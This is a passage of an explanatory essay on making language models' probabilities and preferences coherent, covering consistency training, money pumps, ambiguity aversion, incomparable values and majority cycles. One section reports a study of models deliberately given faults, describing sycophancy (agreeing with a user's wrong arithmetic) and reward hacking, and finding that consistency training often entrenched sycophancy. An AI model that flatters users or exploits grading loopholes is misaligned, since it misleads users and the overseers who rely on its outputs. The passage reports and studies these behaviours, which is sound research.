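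Repairing inconsistent answers can also make them less accurate, because when one of two conflicting answers is right, making them agree can turn it into a wrong one. When Dragonevskiy replaced an untrained model's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of claims and their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of equivalent claims.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace the values of Llama 3.1 8B altogether with the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group of people who deliberate on public questions. To simulate one, they drew profiles of citizens from US census data and had a language model play each citizen. They then used SFT to teach Llama the resulting mixture of choices between outcomes.

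On test questions, Llama's agreement with the majority of the simulated assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political lean became visibly weaker. The training therefore affected comparisons outside the training set. But when the researchers asked open questions, the share of answers in which Llama named the option it valued most fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They describe this behaviour as mostly preserved, but the drop also means that the new values carried over less well from multiple-choice to open questions than the old ones had. The experiment shows that SFT can change which outcomes a small model prefers, but it doesn't show that SFT makes those preferences more coherent.

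### Consistently wrong

Some methods train a model to agree with itself without an external target. In one, the model writes three answers to each question, and the developer trains it on the one it gives the highest probability. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of this general kind on 108 models they had deliberately given a fault.

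One fault was sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. For example, a model might confirm a user's claim that the largest number dividing both 56 and 21 is 14, when it is 7. Consistency training usually made sycophancy worse, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. It helped more often with reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded, and with the broad hostility that can follow narrow training on harmful examples. The best methods reduced these two faults in about 80% and 76% of runs, respectively.

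Africa and Mani suggest that agreement removes faults that vary between answers and strengthens those that stay the same. They prove a version of this for methods that select the highest-scoring of several answers. If the higher-scoring answers tend to be the bad ones, selection makes bad answers more common, and the effect grows with the number of answers. But retraining the models on their own unselected answers accounted for much of the improvement in the other faults, so selection isn't the whole explanation.

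A developer who trained a model to be more consistent about the value of human lives could run into the same problem. If the model usually values lives in one country above lives in another, training it for consistency might make it show that preference every time.

### What consistency is good for

Even so, a model's stable faults are easier to find than erratic ones. If a model always ranks applicants from one university too low, comparing a few pairs of applications that differ only in the university will reveal it. If it does so one time in twenty, a tester may miss it, and an affected applicant can't easily prove it. Pres and colleagues similarly argue that consistency would make models more predictable and easier to audit.

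Consistency also makes a model more useful as part of other software. Liu and colleagues had models rank summaries with a sorting program, which saves time by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5 on single comparisons, but its judgments were more transitive and its rankings were slightly closer to people's.

Protection against exploitation matters more as people let models buy and sell for them. The small Qwen model that would pay more for a mug than it would accept for one could lose its owner money on every round of trading. Perfect protection may be impossible. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must have some incoherent probabilities and circular preferences. But the argument doesn't establish how large these weaknesses are, and an owner may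 not care about one that loses a hundredth of a cent.

### Does an incoherent agent have any reason to change?

The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent agents lose money for nothing. For example, an academic might pay the dean $20 for each of three job swaps and end up with her old contract. But she preferred each new job to the one she gave up, and it isn't obvious why losing $60 should give her more reason to change her preferences than three swaps she saw as improvements give her to keep them.

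One reply is that she would also rather have her old contract than the same contract and $60 less, so by her own standards she has done badly. That is a fair point, but it sets one of her preferences against three others, and logic alone doesn't determine which she should give up. She might also avoid the loss without changing any of them, by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this solution, on the ground that its problems become clear once someone spells out what sticking to the plan involves.

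*There are no coherence theorems* makes a different objection to the argument. It points out that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. The famous theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't establish whether violating an axiom leaves an agent worse off, and the answer differs for each axiom.

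The puzzle about the academic's own reasons matters less for language models. A model that trades for a pension fund may have no reason of its own to avoid losses, but the pensioners have good reason to want its trades to be coherent. That reason applies only where incoherence would cost them money.

### Caution about unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that most models showed with the two urns, violates expected utility theory. Suppose a cautious person thinks that between 30% and 70% of the balls in the unknown urn are red, and she values each bet by its worst case. A ticket that pays $1 for a red ball is then worth 30 cents to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 for a black ball.

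The two prices add up to only 60 cents, but nobody can build a Dutch book against her. She will buy a red ticket for at most 30 cents and sell one for at least 70 cents. Dragonevskiy restates a theorem that such price ranges cannot lead to a sure loss as long as one coherent set of probabilities fits inside all of them, as 50–50 does here. Her caution might also be wise. A doctor who doesn't know whether a new drug harms 1% or 20% of patients may reasonably prefer an old one that harms 8%, even if her best guess for the new drug is slightly lower.

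But her caution can make her miss a sure gain. If someone offers her a red ticket for 35 cents and, in a separate conversation, a black ticket for 35 cents, she refuses both. Together they would have cost 70 cents and paid $1 whichever colour came up. A person might notice this and buy both, but a language model can't if it handles the two offers in separate conversations.

Andrews accepts that ambiguity aversion may be desirable, and notes that economists have tests for weaker sets of axioms that allow it. A developer could therefore penalise contradictions without penalising this caution, but someone would first have to decide which kind of caution the model should have.

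### Values that resist comparison

Completeness may also be too strict a requirement. Suppose a city can afford either ten new hospital beds or a park, and a thoughtful official prefers neither. She may still have no preference if the city can afford eleven beds, although eleven are clearly better than ten. If she had been exactly indifferent at first, the extra bed would have made her prefer the beds. In that case, her values don't put beds and parks on a single scale. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions don't allow for this possibility, and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

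A test that permits only "A" or "B" can't record the official's view. If a developer penalised every conflict among her forced answers, she would look more coherent, but only by giving up her considered judgment and inventing an exchange rate between beds and parks.

Leaving such options unranked can lead to losses. The official might swap eleven beds for the park, later swap the park for ten beds, and end up one bed short. She could avoid this by never taking an option worse than one she had already turned down, but that rule requires a memory of past choices, which a model doesn't have when each request arrives in a new conversation. Its developer would have to supply a record of earlier decisions or accept some losses.

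Yamin and colleagues show that models can learn when not to decide, at least in the simpler case where a fact is missing. They replaced one or both of the costs in some decision problems with an irrelevant sentence. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. SFT raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. But when both costs were given, the trained models still contradicted their own probabilities in 12% to 27% of decisions. Using one model to spot missing costs and another to make the decisions worked better for five of the six models. Learning to recognise a real conflict of values would be harder, because nothing is missing from the question.

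### One model and many outlooks

There may also be good reason for a model that serves millions of people to give different answers to different people. Dragonevskiy describes a case in which half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 80% of the texts in one style and 20% of the texts in another. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in the first style and 20% in the second. He treats this as a defect, because the way someone phrases a question is usually no evidence about whether a claim is true.

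The case for more consistency is less clear on moral questions. A Catholic and a secular humanist who each ask for help in thinking through a relative's wish to die may both want advice that takes their convictions seriously. A model that gave them the same verdict would be more consistent but might help neither. But a model that guessed their convictions from their spelling and changed its verdict to please them would be sycophantic. A reasonable rule is that a model may adopt an outlook when someone openly asks it to, but shouldn't change its own verdict because of a hint.

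Andrews's proposal leaves room for this by giving the model a fixed role for each batch of problems and testing consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that an adviser to a cautious pensioner and an adviser to a venture capitalist should make the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by the people they affect, instead of anyone's preferences. However, Andrews cites work by Wen in which giving a model an expert persona, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices on the shopping test substantially less consistent.

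Combining everyone's views into one set of preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their simulated assembly, doesn't always avoid the problem either. Suppose three citizens rank a clinic, a park and a road from best to worst. The first ranks them clinic, park, road; the second park, road, clinic; and the third road, clinic, park. Two of the three prefer the clinic to the park, two prefer the park to the road, and two prefer the road to the clinic. A model that copied the majority on each choice would have circular preferences, although none of the citizens does. To make it consistent, its developer would have to overrule the majority on at least one of the three choices.
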